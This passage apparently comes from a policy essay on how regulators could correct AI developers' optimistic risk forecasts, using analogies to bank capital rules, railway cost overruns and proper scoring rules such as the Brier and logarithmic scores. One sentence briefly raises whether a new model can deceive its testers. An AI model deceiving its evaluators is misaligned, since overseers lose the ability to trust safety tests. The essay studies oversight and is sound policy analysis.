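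Outside estimates replace some of the developer's judgement. The EU (2024) used standard formulas to set a floor under banks' capital requirements after finding that the banks' own models tended to underestimate risk. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig) found that actual default rates in Germany were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than banks had estimated. In a 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the gap was larger for banks that gained more from it, as one would expect from strategic misrepresentation. AI risk has no standard formula, so an outside estimate would have to come from experts, who have also been wrong about AI. The regulator shouldn't simply take the higher of the two estimates, because if both were unbiased but imprecise, the higher one would be too pessimistic on average.

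Extra review doesn't change the estimate, so it avoids the problem of applying a correction factor derived from 10% forecasts to a risk of 1 in 10,000. However, a developer's record mostly covers models it has already replaced. An old failure is still relevant if the new model uses the same filter, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the new model can deceive its testers.

### Gaming and candour

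A developer that knows the uplift can cancel it out by lowering its estimate, just as the sponsor of a railway can. Suppose the regulator multiplies odds by three and requires a corrected risk below 5%. A developer that believes the risk is 4% would get a corrected figure of 11%, but reporting 1.7% instead would bring the corrected figure just under 5%. An honest competitor would have to delay its release, so the rule could make developers less honest. An audit would eventually detect understated risks of safeguard failure, because safeguards fail fairly often, but it would not detect understated risks of catastrophe.

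Banks seem to have responded to their rule in a similar way. Begley and colleagues found that a bank had more days when losses exceeded its estimates in the quarter after its capital fell, when reporting risk was most expensive. Banks that had just entered the yellow zone had almost five times as many such days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that banks already in the yellow zone had less to lose from another such day, and that the quality of banks' models was unlikely to change sharply at that line. This suggests that a regulator should increase penalties gradually rather than with a large jump at one point.

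An uplift based on each company's known errors would penalise Anthropic for its openness, while xAI would have no uplift. The regulator could reverse this incentive to hide errors by giving a developer with no auditable record a high default uplift and reducing it as evidence accumulates. It could also disregard errors that a company found and reported itself when deciding whether to order extra review, but still use them to estimate the industry's average error.

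### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A flat uplift treats careful and careless forecasters alike. A *proper scoring rule* gives each forecaster a penalty that is lowest on average when it states the probability it really believes. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is one example. If a developer believes the probability is *q* but reports *r*, its expected penalty is:

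*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The developer's report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if the developer reports *r* = *q*, so both understating and exaggerating the risk raise the expected penalty. Suppose the regulator charges a fee of $100 million times the score for each forecast. A developer that believes a safeguard has a 25% chance of failing but reports 10% would expect to pay $2.25 million more than if it had reported 25%. The regulator wouldn't need to know how optimistic the developer was, and the developer couldn't gain by guessing the uplift and lowering its estimate to offset it.

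The incentive to report honestly almost disappears for rare events. If the developer believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 100,000, its expected fee rises by only about $98.

A logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes such errors much more. At $100 million per unit, the understatement would cost the developer about $360,000 on average. But the developer would lose money only if the disaster happened, when it would owe an extra $460 million and might be bankrupt. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the dishonest forecast would save it about $99,000. A company that cares mainly about the next few years would probably still understate the risk.

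Proper scoring also works only if the forecast doesn't affect anything else the developer wants. If a reassuring estimate brings forward a release worth $50 million, an extra fee of $2.25 million won't deter the developer from giving one. Sizova models a solution for banks, in which the regulator sets capital requirements and penalties together so that banks do best by telling the truth. An AI regulator would find this harder, because it would have to know roughly how much an earlier release was worth. It could instead score safeguard forecasts that don't determine whether a release goes ahead, and use the scores to decide how closely to review the developer's other claims.

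### Could a regulator lawfully use a corrected figure?

Correcting a risk estimate is useful only if the correction can affect a decision. California's Office of Emergency Services can't approve or block a release under SB 53, so it could use a corrected figure only in its own analysis or to argue for stronger powers. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. An average error across the industry probably wouldn't justify that concern by itself, because it isn't evidence about the particular model.

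American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. In a 1980 case about workers' exposure to benzene, the US Supreme Court struck down a safety limit because the agency hadn't shown that the existing risk was significant. But the lead opinion accepted that an agency may use cautious assumptions that have reputable scientific support. State courts apply their own law, but by similar reasoning an uplift based on audited AI forecasts would be easier to defend than one taken from railways.

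The regulator's position would be stronger if it published the method beforehand and let developers challenge the result, as banks can in the yellow zone. It would be stronger still if the legislature wrote the correction into law, as the EU did with its floor for banks. A corrected figure shouldn't serve as proof that a developer's original statement was false, since an honest forecast can be too low.

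### Acting now or waiting for data

One argument for a provisional uplift is that leaving an estimate uncorrected assumes the developer is unbiased, which seems doubtful for companies whose release plans depend on the answer. The British Treasury introduced its uplifts with data on only 50 projects and refined the approach later. If better evidence could reduce the uplift, developers would also have a reason to keep good records. When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, a regulator may reasonably accept some unnecessary precautions to avoid relying on a forecast that is too low.

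The case for waiting is that any correction chosen now would come from other fields, where the size of the error varies widely. Railways cost about 40% more than estimated, while the American mines polluted water about 3.8 times as often as a generous reading of their forecasts implied. A stated risk of 10% would become 14% with the railway correction and 38% with the mining one, and nobody has a good argument for applying either to AI.

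Applying an uplift early could also spoil the data needed to improve it. If developers start to adjust their forecasts in response, the regulator will never learn how optimistic their forecasts would be without an uplift. Delaying an uplift for safeguards would do relatively little harm, because a batch of six-month forecasts could resolve within a year. For catastrophes, waiting won't produce the data, so a regulator would have to use a floor or a safety margin anyway.

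The Basel Committee gave supervisors time to collect data. Its rules took effect by the end of 1997, and the first formal count of banks' errors came a year later. An AI regulator could do the same by registering developers' forecasts for a year without applying any upward correction, while requiring the same safety margin of every large developer from the start.
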